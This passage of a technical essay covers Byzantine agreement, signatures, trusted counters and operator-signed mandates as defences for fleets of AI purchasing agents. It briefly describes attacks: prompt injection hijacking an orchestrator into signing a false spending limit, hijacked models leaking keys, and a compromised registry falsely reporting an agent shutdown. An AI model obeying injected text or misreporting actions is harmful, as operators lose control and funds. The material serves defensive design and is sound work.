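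It also matters whether the operator chooses broadcast or agreement. An orchestrator distributing version 8 needs only broadcast. If the agents have lost track of the orchestrator and want to work out the current version from their own copies, they need agreement, which requires at least six of the ten to be honest.

### How much communication is unavoidable

Dolev and Strong proved that, even with signatures, tolerating f compromised agents still takes at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case. For a fleet of 100 agents built to tolerate 33 compromised ones, that means at least 34 rounds.

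Dolev and Reischuk (1982; journal version 1985) proved in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* that, for broadcast with signatures, the honest agents must send at least n(f + 1)/4 signatures in some runs. For n = 100 and f = 33, that is 100 × 34/4 = 850 signatures.

The proof compares two runs with no compromised agents. The orchestrator sends 10,000 in the first run and 100,000 in the second. Suppose some agent, P, exchanges signatures with only 33 others across both runs. An attacker who controls those 33 can make them treat P as in the first run and everyone else as in the second. The attacker doesn't need to forge any signatures, because P sees only those from the 33 and no other agent sees P's. P then adopts 10,000, while the other honest agents adopt 100,000. To rule this out, every agent must exchange signatures with at least 34 others. That makes at least 100 ×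 34/2 = 1,700 exchanges over the two runs, so at least one run contains 850 or more.

Their lower bound on messages is the larger of (n − 1)/2 and (1 + f/2)². For the same fleet these are 49.5 and about 306, so at least 306 messages are necessary. In the proof, at least half the agents would fail to adopt a particular one of the two limits if they received no messages. The attacker compromises about 17 of these agents and makes each ignore the first 16 or so messages it receives. If the honest agents sent one of them no more than that, the attacker could instead leave that agent honest and compromise every agent that would have sent it a message. It would then receive no messages and fail to adopt the limit that the others adopted. The honest agents therefore have to send each of the 17 about 18 messages.

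Dolev-Strong is well above both bounds. With an honest orchestrator, 100 agents send 99 + 99 × 99 = 9,900 messages. Dolev and Reischuk found an algorithm whose message count grows only as fast as their bound. A core of 2f + 1 agents, 67 in this fleet, first agrees on the limit, and each honest core member ends up with a statement of the limit signed by at least f other members. The core then passes the result to the remaining 33 agents. This algorithm sends fewer messages but takes many more rounds, 3f + 3 = 102 for the core alone.

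An operator can't avoid the quadratic growth by choosing an easier version of the problem. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023) proves that every non-trivial agreement problem needs a number of messages that grows with f². This bound applies to deterministic protocols. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) notes that randomised protocols can use close to linear communication if a small chance of failure is acceptable.

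### Compressing certificates

After a Dolev-Strong broadcast, the honest agents all hold the same limit, but they may not be able to prove it to anyone else. Suppose an eleventh agent joins the next day and asks for the current specification. A chain of four signatures proves that at least one honest agent recorded the limit, but in the example above, both 10,000 and 100,000 could have had such a chain. If eight of the ten agents are compromised, they can also lie to the newcomer, which can't tell which two agents to believe.

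A quorum certificate, such as the seven signed commits in Castro and Liskov's protocol, solves this problem for fleets with enough honest agents. But a list of seven signatures takes seven times as much space as one, and agents have to send such lists repeatedly.

Threshold signatures reduce the list to a single signature. The fleet has one public key, and each agent uses its own private key to produce a partial signature. Anyone who collects enough partial signatures on the same message can combine them into one ordinary-sized signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If the threshold is seven and three agents are compromised, the attackers still need partial signatures from four honest agents. In most schemes, the combined signature doesn't reveal which seven agents signed, so an operator who wants to investigate later should keep the partial signatures.

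*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for partially synchronous networks built around this idea. Agents send their votes only to the orchestrator, which combines them into a certificate and sends it back to everyone. A change goes through three rounds of voting and a final announcement. With ten agents, the orchestrator sends 4 × 9 messages and receives 3 × 9 votes, for a total of 63 messages, compared with 180 in Castro and Liskov's protocol. With a hundred agents, the totals are 693 and 19,800.

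The saving is larger when the orchestrator has to be replaced. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, a new orchestrator must justify its proposal by forwarding reports from seven agents, and each report may contain a certificate of seven signatures. Sending these to nine agents can take 7 × 7 × 9 = 441 signatures. A new HotStuff orchestrator forwards only the newest certificate it has received, which takes 9 signatures.

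The extra round of voting makes this possible. An agent commits itself to a change only after seven agents have confirmed that they hold a certificate for it. Because quorums overlap, the new orchestrator will then learn of the certificate, and the other agents can check it without seeing the reports. Despite the extra round, HotStuff's speed was comparable to that of BFT-SMaRt, an established system, in tests with over 100 machines.

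None of this contradicts Dolev and Reischuk's bounds. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) explains that their bound on signatures doesn't limit the amount of data, because one combined signature can represent many. Their bound on messages still holds. HotStuff's traffic grows linearly with n under each orchestrator, but if f compromised orchestrators come one after another, the total grows with f × n. HotStuff also still needs 3f + 1 agents, because combining signatures makes certificates smaller without changing how many agents have to vote.

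### What the signatures cost next to a model call

In a fleet of 31 agents built to tolerate ten compromised ones, the longest chain in Dolev-Strong has 11 signatures. Each signature is 64 bytes with Ed25519, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, and 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers.

| What the agents send | With Ed25519 | With ML-DSA-44 |
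| --- | --- | --- |
| One chain of 11 signatures | 704 bytes | 26,620 bytes |
| One quorum certificate of 21 separate signatures | 1,344 bytes | 50,820 bytes |
| All signatures in a Dolev-Strong broadcast by an honest orchestrator | 0.12 MB | 4.4 MB |

In the last row, 30 messages carry one signature and 900 carry two. Even 4.4 megabytes is about the size of a photograph, and the fleet sends it only when the specification changes.

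Checking signatures also takes little time. In *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Veronese, Correia and colleagues measured about 0.6 milliseconds to verify an RSA signature on a Pentium 4, a processor from the early 2000s, so checking a chain of 11 would take 6 to 7 milliseconds. A call to a large language model usually takes seconds, hundreds of times longer.

The comparison changes if the model itself takes part in the protocol. If each of the 31 agents made one model call per round, an 11-round broadcast would need 31 × 11 = 341 calls. A chain of ML-DSA signatures written out as text would add about 35,500 meaningless characters to a prompt, and a model couldn't verify them reliably. An ordinary program should check the signatures and give the model only the text that the fleet adopts. The number of rounds then matters more than the number of bytes, because 11 rounds take 11 seconds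 at one second each but almost two hours at ten minutes each.

### If someone can forge signatures

All of these protocols assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

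The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so it is unclear whether Ed25519 is affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, which would include Ed25519 (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). Prince had received a briefing, but the two companies haven't confirmed that these algorithms are affected.

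If attackers could forge signatures, agents could no longer tell who had lied. A compromised B could show A a limit of 100,000 with the orchestrator's forged signature, and A would conclude that an honest orchestrator had lied. In Dolev-Strong, one attacker could supply all four signatures in the last round and make honest agents decide on different values. A fleet of ten that relied on signatures to tolerate more than three compromised agents would lose that guarantee. It could still tolerate three with the oral-messages algorithm if the network itself identified the sender of each message.

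ML-DSA seems the safer choice at present, though its mathematics is under scrutiny too. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack is far from practical, since using it against ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. The last recommendation looks wise given Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reported in July that a model had helped to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme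 that no production system used.

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. If agents require valid Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44 signatures on every message, an attacker has to break both schemes. Adding the Ed25519 signatures lengthens the chain of 11 from 26,620 bytes to 27,324, an increase of less than 3%. Using ML-DSA's highest security level instead, with signatures of 4,627 bytes, would nearly double the chain to 50,897 bytes. Neither increase seems a good reason for a fleet to go without the protection. Threshold signatures may be harder to replace, because the most common compact schemes use elliptic curves and ML-DSA has no built-in way to combine partial signatures.

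### Who controls the keys

An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to forge its signature. Suppose text on a supplier's web page causes the orchestrator's model to announce a limit of 100,000, and the program around the model signs whatever the model sends. The signature is valid, and every check the other agents make will succeed.

The theory already allows for hijacked agents with valid keys. Yin and colleagues assume that the adversary learns the private keys of all compromised machines, and Dolev and Reischuk assume that compromised agents can together produce any message that needs only their own signatures. A hijacked agent with a valid key therefore counts as one of the f compromised agents, and the honest agents still agree with each other, although the value they agree on may be 100,000.

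A stolen key can make an agent count as compromised even while the agent behaves perfectly. If the ten purchasing agents keep their keys in one cloud account, a single stolen password lets an attacker sign as all ten, which is more than any protocol can tolerate. If a model reveals its key while hijacked, the attacker can keep signing messages in its name after the hijacking ends, until the operator replaces the key.

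The private key should therefore never appear in anything the model can read. A separate program can hold the key and sign messages on request. A hijacked agent could still get false messages signed, but the attacker wouldn't have the key afterwards. The program could also refuse to sign two different texts as version 8. If attackers can't alter the program, even a fully compromised agent can't equivocate.

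### Trusted counters

The MinBFT protocol, by Veronese and colleagues, uses a small trusted component of this sort that contains only a counter and a signing key. When an agent submits a message, the component increases the counter by one and returns a certificate that ties the new number to that message. It never reuses or skips a number, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

Suppose a compromised orchestrator again wants to send a lower limit to some agents and a supplier change to others, both as number 8. The component will certify only one of them as 8, and the other becomes 9. Agents that receive only 9 can see that 8 is missing and wait for it. The orchestrator can keep them waiting until they replace it, but it can't make them install the two changes in a different order from the other agents.

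The counters lower the requirement from 3f + 1 agents to 2f + 1, even when messages may be late. To tolerate three compromised agents, MinBFT needs seven agents and a quorum of four. Two quorums of four out of seven may share only one agent, and that agent may be compromised. Without a counter, it could vote for different changes in each quorum. The counter prevents this by numbering its votes too, so the other agents would notice if one were missing. The proof that signatures don't help under partial synchrony relied on the agents in Centre sending conflicting messages to East and West, which the counters prevent.

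With these counters, a fleet of ten could tolerate four compromised agents instead of three. This modest gain depends on a new assumption that nobody can tamper with the counters. In the fleet of seven, one broken counter would be enough to cause a split if it were in the agent that two quorums share.

The counter's safety depends on where it runs. Veronese and colleagues tested one version in a separate virtual machine and another in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. A request took 2.3 milliseconds with the fastest virtual-machine version and 1,617 milliseconds with the chip, mostly because the chip took 797 milliseconds to produce each certificate. The chip also allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds, which would seriously limit a busy database but would hardly matter for a fleet that changes its specification once a day. Only the chip could withstand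 a malicious administrator, and neither version could withstand someone with physical access to the machine. The virtual-machine prototype also didn't save its counter when the machine restarted, so it would have been vulnerable to the snapshot attack on trusted hardware from the previous section.

*Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) proves that trusted components can't raise the number of tolerable faults unless more than two thirds of the participants have one. In the purchasing fleet, at least seven of the ten agents would need trusted counters.

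Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved that preventing equivocation doesn't by itself lower the n > 3f requirement for agreement in an asynchronous network. For example, an orchestrator that can't send conflicting limits could still send 100,000 to B and nothing to A. If B then tells A about the 100,000 but can't prove it received that limit, A can't tell whether B made it up. Agents also need transferable authentication, which lets a third agent verify who sent a forwarded message. With both properties, Clement and colleagues could convert protocols that tolerate only crashes into ones that tolerate Byzantine faults. MinBFT's certificates provide both, because each one ties a number to a single message and any agent in the fleet can check a forwarded copy.

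## When is the operator's signature enough without a vote?

In the examples so far, the orchestrator signed the specification, so a compromised orchestrator could sign two conflicting limits. If the operator signed it instead, the orchestrator could only deliver the text, not alter it.

Suppose the operator signs version 8 of the purchasing fleet's specification, and the signature covers the text, the version number and the fleet's name. Each agent has had the operator's public key since installation. A program around the model accepts a new text only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the current one. If the other nine agents are compromised and all report a limit of 100,000, the tenth rejects it because they can't produce the operator's signature. Authenticity doesn't depend on how many agents are compromised, so the agents don't need to vote. Delivery takes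 ten messages from the operator, compared with 90 between the agents in Dolev-Strong and 180 in Castro and Liskov's protocol.

Those protocols need the extra messages in case the sender lies, but this argument assumes the operator doesn't. A vote could make matters worse. If the agents adopted whatever text most of them reported, six compromised agents could replace the operator's version with their own.

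The argument also assumes that the operator's key is secure and that every agent starts with the right public key. Even then, it leaves several cases open:

| Case | Smallest sufficient mechanism | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone replays an old version | Version counter, plus an expiry date | An agent that has lost its counter accepts old texts until they expire |
| Someone withholds an update | Expiry date | Whoever blocks messages can stop the fleet |
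| Two texts carry the same number | Public log to expose them, or one round of voting to prevent a split | The log exposes a split only afterwards |
| The orchestrator writes subgoals | Signed limits, checked wherever an agent acts | Bad choices within the limits |
| Several parties may amend the text | Multi-party signing | Rival drafts can block each other |
| Someone steals an operator's key | Multi-party signing | The thief may steal enough keys |
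| A registry that has to count or decide is compromised | Full agreement among copies of the registry | The copies can still leak data |

### Old versions and missing ones

Version 5, which approves a supplier the operator has since dropped, still has a valid signature. An agent rejects it only if the agent remembers having version 7 and can see that 5 is lower. A newly installed agent has no earlier number to compare, and an attacker who restores an agent from an old snapshot also restores the old number. Tamper-proof storage for the number would solve the snapshot problem. An expiry date limits both problems without special hardware, but the agent needs a clock that the attacker can't set back.

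Expiry dates also help when an update never arrives. Suppose the operator signs version 7 at 9:00 on Monday, valid for 24 hours, and drops a fraudulent supplier in version 8 at noon. If the orchestrator withholds version 8, the agents can keep buying from that supplier until version 7 expires at 9:00 on Tuesday, when they stop. If the signature lasted only an hour and the operator renewed it hourly, the agents would stop within an hour. But any network failure longer than an hour would also stop the fleet, and an attacker could do the same by blocking messages.

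Short expiry times force the operator to sign often, which means keeping the key on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. The operator can reduce this risk by using two keys. An offline key signs the specification, and an online key signs hourly statements that version 7 is still current. A thief with only the online key could keep certifying an old version as current but couldn't sign a new one. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software updates, divides its keys in a similar way.

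Agents can also forward the newest signed text to each other. Nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature, so one route without a compromised agent is enough. If three agents are compromised, four separate routes guarantee that at least one has no compromised agent, whereas unsigned messages need seven routes. An agent the attacker has completely cut off won't receive version 8 under any protocol, including one with a vote.

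### Two texts with the same number

An honest operator can sign two different texts as version 8 by accident, for example if two employees publish changes at the same moment. A signing program that refuses to use a version number twice would prevent this. If an attacker controls that program, the agents need another way to detect that two texts share a number.

A public append-only log is a list that anyone can read and that its keeper can only extend. Agents accept a text only with proof that it is in the log, so the operator's staff can watch the log for versions they didn't write. To keep these proofs short, the log's keeper computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs it. Proving that a log of 1,024 entries contains a given text takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's list extends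 yesterday's. Web browsers rely on logs like this to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The keeper might also be dishonest and show four agents a list with a spending limit of $100,000 and the rest a list with a limit of $10,000. It would have to sign two incompatible hashes, so any two agents shown different lists could prove the fraud by comparing them. But the four agents could spend $400,000 before anyone compares hashes.

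Preventing the split takes one round of voting. Each of the ten agents votes for the first correctly signed text it receives as version 8, and adopts a text only after receiving seven signed votes for it. If at most three agents are compromised, two texts can't both get seven votes. This is weaker than full agreement because the vote may not produce a result. If the honest agents split four to three and the compromised ones stay silent, neither text passes and the fleet remains on version 7. That seems acceptable when the operator's system is signing contradictory instructions. A fleet needs full agreement only if it has to settle on one of the two texts.

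### Several people who may change the text

Suppose four managers may amend the specification, and the operator expects at most one of them to be dishonest or have their key stolen. If the agents require three signatures on every version, one stolen key isn't enough to forge a text. Two conflicting texts for the same version number can't both get three signatures, because any two sets of three managers share an honest one, who signs only one text per version number.

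These are the same numbers as for Byzantine agreement with f = 1, but they now apply to the managers. The number of compromised agents still doesn't matter, because an agent only has to count three valid signatures.

The managers can still get stuck if two of them sign a limit of 12,000 and the other two sign 8,000. Neither text then has three signatures, and an honest manager who switched sides would break the rule that prevents conflicts. To resolve this safely, the managers' computers need a full agreement protocol, such as Castro and Liskov's. Which amendment should win is a separate question. The company can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing the text, so that finance alone signs the spending limit and procurement alone signs the supplier list. Each part can then have its own version counter, and the two departments don't have to agree.

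None of this helps if the operator is malicious or an attacker controls three of the four managers, because the false text then has every signature it needs. A log would leave evidence, but the agents could reject the text only by judging its content.

### Tasks that the orchestrator writes

The operator can't sign every instruction in advance, because the orchestrator writes subgoals each morning, such as "buy 40 printers by Friday". A compromised orchestrator could write "buy 400". A vote would ensure that the agents all hold the same task, but it wouldn't show that the operator allowed it. It is simpler for the operator to sign limits and for someone outside the fleet to check each purchase against them.

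Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to online shopping. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes control of it. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

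In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, a purchase without the user present works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", which lists conditions such as permitted shops, products and amounts.
2. The user approves it on a screen that ordinary code controls, without a language model, and a program signs it. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
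3. The agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions and signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase.
4. The shop checks both mandates for the goods, and the company that supplies the payment details checks both for the payment. Both use ordinary code, and must reject a mandate with a condition they don't recognise.

In one of the documentation's examples, the user permits the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to 200 dollars, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent buys a pair for 199 dollars.

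In the purchasing fleet, the operator could sign a daily mandate for each agent that lists the approved suppliers and sets a budget of $10,000. If a compromised orchestrator told four agents that the limit was $100,000, they might believe it, but the payment company would refuse anything above $10,000. This is stronger than agreement on the text because it limits what the agents can do, whatever they believe. However, it works only for rules that a program can check. An agent could still buy useless printers from an approved supplier, and no mandate covers actions that don't involve a payment.

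AP2 leaves some of the earlier cases open. Its mandate types have version numbers, but these identify the format, not which of a user's instructions is newer. If the operator lowers the budget at noon, a hijacked agent could keep presenting the morning's mandate until it expires. The specification therefore recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. It also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so an orchestrator has no standard way to pass on part of its mandate. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card-standards body EMVCo is developing a way for card companies to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

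Budgets are harder to enforce than supplier lists because checking a budget requires a record of earlier purchases as well as the signed mandate. AP2 tells the shopping agent's language model not to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, and suggests that ordinary code could check each purchase before the agent signs it. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. The problem is worse if all ten agents share a budget of 10,000. Two agents could each spend 8,000 at once through different payment companies, and each purchase would look valid on its own. Someone has to put the purchases in order and keep the total. If the operator trusts whoever does this, a single counter is enough.

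### A registry that counts and decides

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri et al., 2025) describes a registry of this kind that controls which agents may contact each other. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write a policy for each one stating who may contact it and how often. When agent A requests contact with agent B, the Provider checks B's policy and a counter of earlier contacts. If the contact is allowed, the Provider gives A a one-time key, from which the two agents derive an access token that expires after a set time or number of requests.

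SAGA protects users against malicious agents but assumes the Provider is honest. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) dropped that assumption and carried out 16 attacks from inside the Provider. Seven came from the part that handles requests, two from the part that makes access decisions, and seven from the database. In one attack, the Provider discarded a user's request to shut down an agent and reported success. In another, the database altered a contact policy whenever the Provider read it, so that anyone could contact the agent.

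If policies were signed and had version numbers, an honest program that checked them would detect an altered policy. These checks wouldn't stop the Provider from approving a contact that the policy forbids, or from giving an attacker all of an agent's one-time keys at once. Both attacks succeeded, and neither requires changing the policy the user wrote.

Laws and colleagues propose several defences. SAGA-BFT runs each of the Provider's components on 3f + 1 machines, which must agree on every operation. It prevents all the attacks on integrity and availability as long as at most f machines per component are compromised. It doesn't protect private data, because a compromised machine can still leak what it stores. SAGA-MON compares the requests the Provider receives with the changes in its database. SAGA-AUD sends test requests with known answers, such as a request to reach an agent that the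 auditor has just shut down. SAGA-HYB uses SAGA-BFT for the most sensitive users and monitoring for the others.

| Design | Effect on a lying Provider | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay per contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGA | None | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-MON | Detects lies from logs | About 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | Detects lies with test requests | About 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
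| SAGA-BFT | Prevents lies from taking effect | About 1% | 2.45 s |
| SAGA-HYB, one part in ten on SAGA-BFT | Prevents lies there, detects them elsewhere | Not given | 0.63 s on average |

The throughput figures are for the most common type of request. The fall to 1% matters only for a registry that handles many requests. It would hardly affect a fleet that changes its specification once a day, and even for individual contacts, 2.45 seconds is short next to the 8 to 34 seconds that the language models spent on each test task. The comparison between SAGA and SAGA-BFT is also rough. The benchmarks replicated only the database, so a full SAGA-BFT would probably be slower, but the two systems ran on different database software, which may account for part of the gap.

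The two lower-overhead designs detect attacks only after they have begun. When the Provider corrupted 30% of requests in a test, the monitor caught every attack after a short delay. But the monitor relies on its record of the traffic and its view of the database, so an attacker who controls those can avoid detection.

Laws and colleagues give the expected time for an audit to detect corruption as δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m), where the Provider corrupts each request with probability α, a check recognises a corrupted answer with probability q, and the auditor makes m checks every δ seconds. In their test, three checks every 15 seconds were relevant to the attacks, q was 1 and α was 0.3, which gives an expected detection time of about 23 seconds. If the Provider corrupted only 1% of requests, detection would take more than eight minutes on average.

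The formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditor like everyone else. An attacker interested only in the purchasing fleet could answer all other users correctly, so their audits would find nothing. The fleet's operator would have to run its own test requests and make them look like ordinary ones.

Designs without a vote seem good enough for a goal specification if the operator can reverse whatever happens before detection. A bad contact policy may do little harm if someone corrects it after a minute, but a payment of 100,000 dollars may be impossible to recover, so I would put spending limits in the part of the specification that Byzantine agreement protects.

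### A platform that one of the parties runs

The attacker in Laws and colleagues' paper is an intruder, but the company that runs the registry may also have a reason to cheat, for example when agents from several organisations share a platform that one of the organisations owns. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin simulated this case in the last of four studies in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). They placed ten agents, all using the same Grok model, in a virtual town where agents could work, talk, vote and attempt crimes such as theft and intimidation. Three agents belonged to organisation A, three to B and four to C. One of C's agents, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict.

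In two conditions, C ran the platform, blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged all reports of crimes. In the other two, each organisation checked signed actions on its own computer. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found a signed record of the crime.

C was honest in one condition of each pair and cheated in the other. When it cheated, a script let C's own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from C's log, and filed a false report against an innocent agent of A or B every four simulated hours. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days.

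| Who checks actions | Is C honest? | Crimes by C's agents | Crime attempts blocked | False reports upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C alone | Yes | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| C alone | No | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Each organisation | Yes | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Each organisation | No | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

With an honest host, the central platform worked as well as the shared record. When C cheated on the central platform, it rejected all 42 genuine complaints, and each false report led to an innocent agent being punished.

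Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected these results from the protocol's design, so the results mainly confirm that the rules worked as written. C couldn't vote on its own agents' actions, and it couldn't produce a crime record with an innocent agent's signature. The agents had no way to attack the protocol, and the simulation relied on one honest program to carry out accepted actions. Two of the three authors designed CoordX, the protocol being tested, though the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published all its data.

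Byzantine agreement on a network with late messages needs at least four organisations to tolerate one dishonest one. CoordX could manage with three because the organisations didn't have to choose between two valid proposals. Each one applied the same fixed rule to a signed action, and any one of them could block it by refusing. This let a single honest organisation stop a crime, but it would also let a single dishonest one stop a legitimate action. The study didn't test this, since C always applied the rules correctly to the agents of A and B. In a purchasing fleet with the same rule, one hostile organisation could block all the other organisations' purchases.

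The researchers expected the agents of A and B to stop reporting crimes once their reports had no effect, but they filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents, although the rules allowed it. This result comes from only one model over two simulated days, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't count on agents to notice a dishonest registry and work around it.

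## Can honest agents agree on the wrong specification?

Suppose the purchasing fleet's operator never signed the specification, and after a system failure the ten agents must work out the current version from their own copies. Four honest agents hold version 7, with a limit of 10,000 dollars a day. Three honest agents missed an update and still hold version 6, with a limit of 8,000. The three compromised agents report a limit of 100,000. A correct agreement protocol will leave all seven honest agents with the same limit, but that limit may be 100,000, because the usual validity condition rules this out only when all honest agents start with the same value.

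The same can happen in Castro and Liskov's protocol if the orchestrator is compromised and the agents have no signature from the operator to check.

### Four validity rules

Whether the protocol may settle on 100,000 depends on its validity rule. Four rules are common:

- Weak validity: if all agents are honest and start with the same value, they decide on it. Ten honest agents that hold 10,000 must keep it. If one of the ten is compromised, the rule permits any result, even if the other nine all hold 10,000.
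- Strong unanimity: if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on it. If seven honest agents hold 10,000 and three compromised ones propose 100,000, the result must be 10,000. If one of the seven holds 8,000 instead, the rule permits 100,000.
- Strong consensus: the result must be a value that some honest agent started with. The fleet described above could settle on 10,000 or 8,000 but not on 100,000. The rule doesn't distinguish current versions from old ones.
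- External validity: the result must pass a test that every agent can run. If the test is that the limit is at most 20,000, the ten agents can't adopt 100,000. They could adopt 20,000, although no honest agent proposed it.

Strong unanimity is the usual condition, but papers name the conditions differently. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) calls it "Strong Validity", while *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) uses "strong validity" for strong consensus.

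If there are only two possible values, strong unanimity guarantees strong consensus. If no honest agent started with the agreed value, they all started with the other one, and strong unanimity would have required them to agree on that. The two rules differ when there are more than two values. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of machines that must agree on a room's temperature. Because of small measurement errors, the honest machines almost never start with exactly the same number, so strong unanimity allows them to agree on a compromised machine's temperature.

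### How many agents strong consensus needs

Strong consensus seems the natural rule for a goal specification, but it needs more agents as the number of possible values grows. Neiger proved this in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (1993), and his 1994 journal version gives the bound n > max(3, m) × f, where n is the number of agents, f is the number of compromised agents, and m is the number of possible values.

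To see where m comes from, suppose that eight agents must choose between four candidate specifications, and that two agents start with each. Up to two of the eight may be compromised. All eight follow the protocol and settle on candidate A. But the two that started with A may be compromised even though they followed the protocol, in which case no honest agent started with A. The same is true of B, C and D, so every possible result might break the rule, even if the agents sign their messages.

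With nine agents, at least three start with the same candidate. If each agent announces its candidate by Byzantine broadcast, all honest agents get the same list of nine and can adopt the most common candidate. At least three agents announced it and at most two are compromised, so at least one honest agent started with it. With 50 candidates, a fleet of 100 could again have two agents starting with each candidate, so 101 agents are needed.

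If messages may be late, the fleet has to be able to decide without hearing from f of its agents. The remaining n − f must then number more than m × f, which gives n > (m + 1) × f. For f = 2, the smallest fleets are:

| Candidate specifications | Synchronous, unsigned | Synchronous, signed | Messages may be late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 50 | 101 | 101 | 103 |

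Signatures make a difference only when there are two candidates. Nine or 101 broadcasts with the oral-messages algorithm would take an enormous number of messages. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) gives efficient protocols and tight bounds for synchronous and asynchronous networks, with and without cryptography.

No operator can run enough agents to meet the bound for free text. A specification of only 100 characters, using the 26 letters and the space, could be any of 27^100 texts, or about 10^143. Operators who want strong consensus could publish a short list of candidates, but anyone who can publish an authentic list could probably just sign the right text.

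The bound describes the worst case, in which the honest agents hold many different texts. After a missed update, they would more often hold two. At least four of the seven honest agents would then have the same text, and the three compromised agents can't produce four copies of a forgery. If all ten agents broadcast their texts, the most common text therefore comes from an honest agent. If the honest agents hold three texts, they may split three, two and two, and a forgery with three copies would tie with the largest group.

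The fleet can avoid that risk if the protocol is allowed to end without a result. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a condition called intrusion tolerance, under which the honest agents settle either on an honest agent's value or on a symbol that means "no value". The purchasing agents would adopt the most common text only if at least four of them had announced it, and would otherwise stop buying and call the operator. This works for any number of possible texts. For a goal specification, allowing no result seems better than requiring one, since an hour without purchases usually costs less than a day under a forged limit.

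Another option is to consider how many honest agents support each value. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003), also by Fitzi and Garay, introduced differential consensus, which requires that no value have over δ more honest supporters than the chosen one. According to Cachin and colleagues, δ must be at least 2f in an asynchronous network. For three compromised agents out of thirteen, δ is therefore 6. Suppose that seven of the ten honest agents hold version 7 and three hold version 6. A forgery has no honest supporters, so it is seven behind version 7 and the protocol can't choose it. Version 6 is only four behind, so the protocol could still choose it, even though it is outdated. In a fleet of ten with three compromised agents, the rule excludes a forgery only if all seven honest agents hold version 7, so it offers no more protection than strong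 unanimity.

### Testing the result

External validity doesn't depend on how many texts are possible or on who proposed them. Cachin and colleagues define the test as a rule that all agents know and can compute efficiently. It is easy to add to Castro and Liskov's protocol or to HotStuff, because each agent just runs the test on every proposal and votes only for those that pass. Checking the operator's signature is one such test.

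Civit and Gilbert explain that blockchains rely on external validity because the computers that run them rarely propose identical blocks of transactions. Strong unanimity would therefore almost never apply, and faulty computers could fill the chain with invalid transactions. Agents that each draft their own budget or plan would also rarely propose identical ones, so strong unanimity would rarely protect them either.

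External validity lets a compromised orchestrator pick the worst value that passes the test. If the test permits any limit up to 20,000, the orchestrator can propose 20,000 every day. In Civit and Gilbert's formal framework, external validity counts as a trivial rule because any fixed valid value is always acceptable. They reply that a blockchain can't decide on a fixed value this way, since its computers can't forge a client's signature and must first receive a signed transaction. But if a fleet's agents already hold a validly signed version 7, they could keep it forever and satisfy the rule, unless it has an expiry date.

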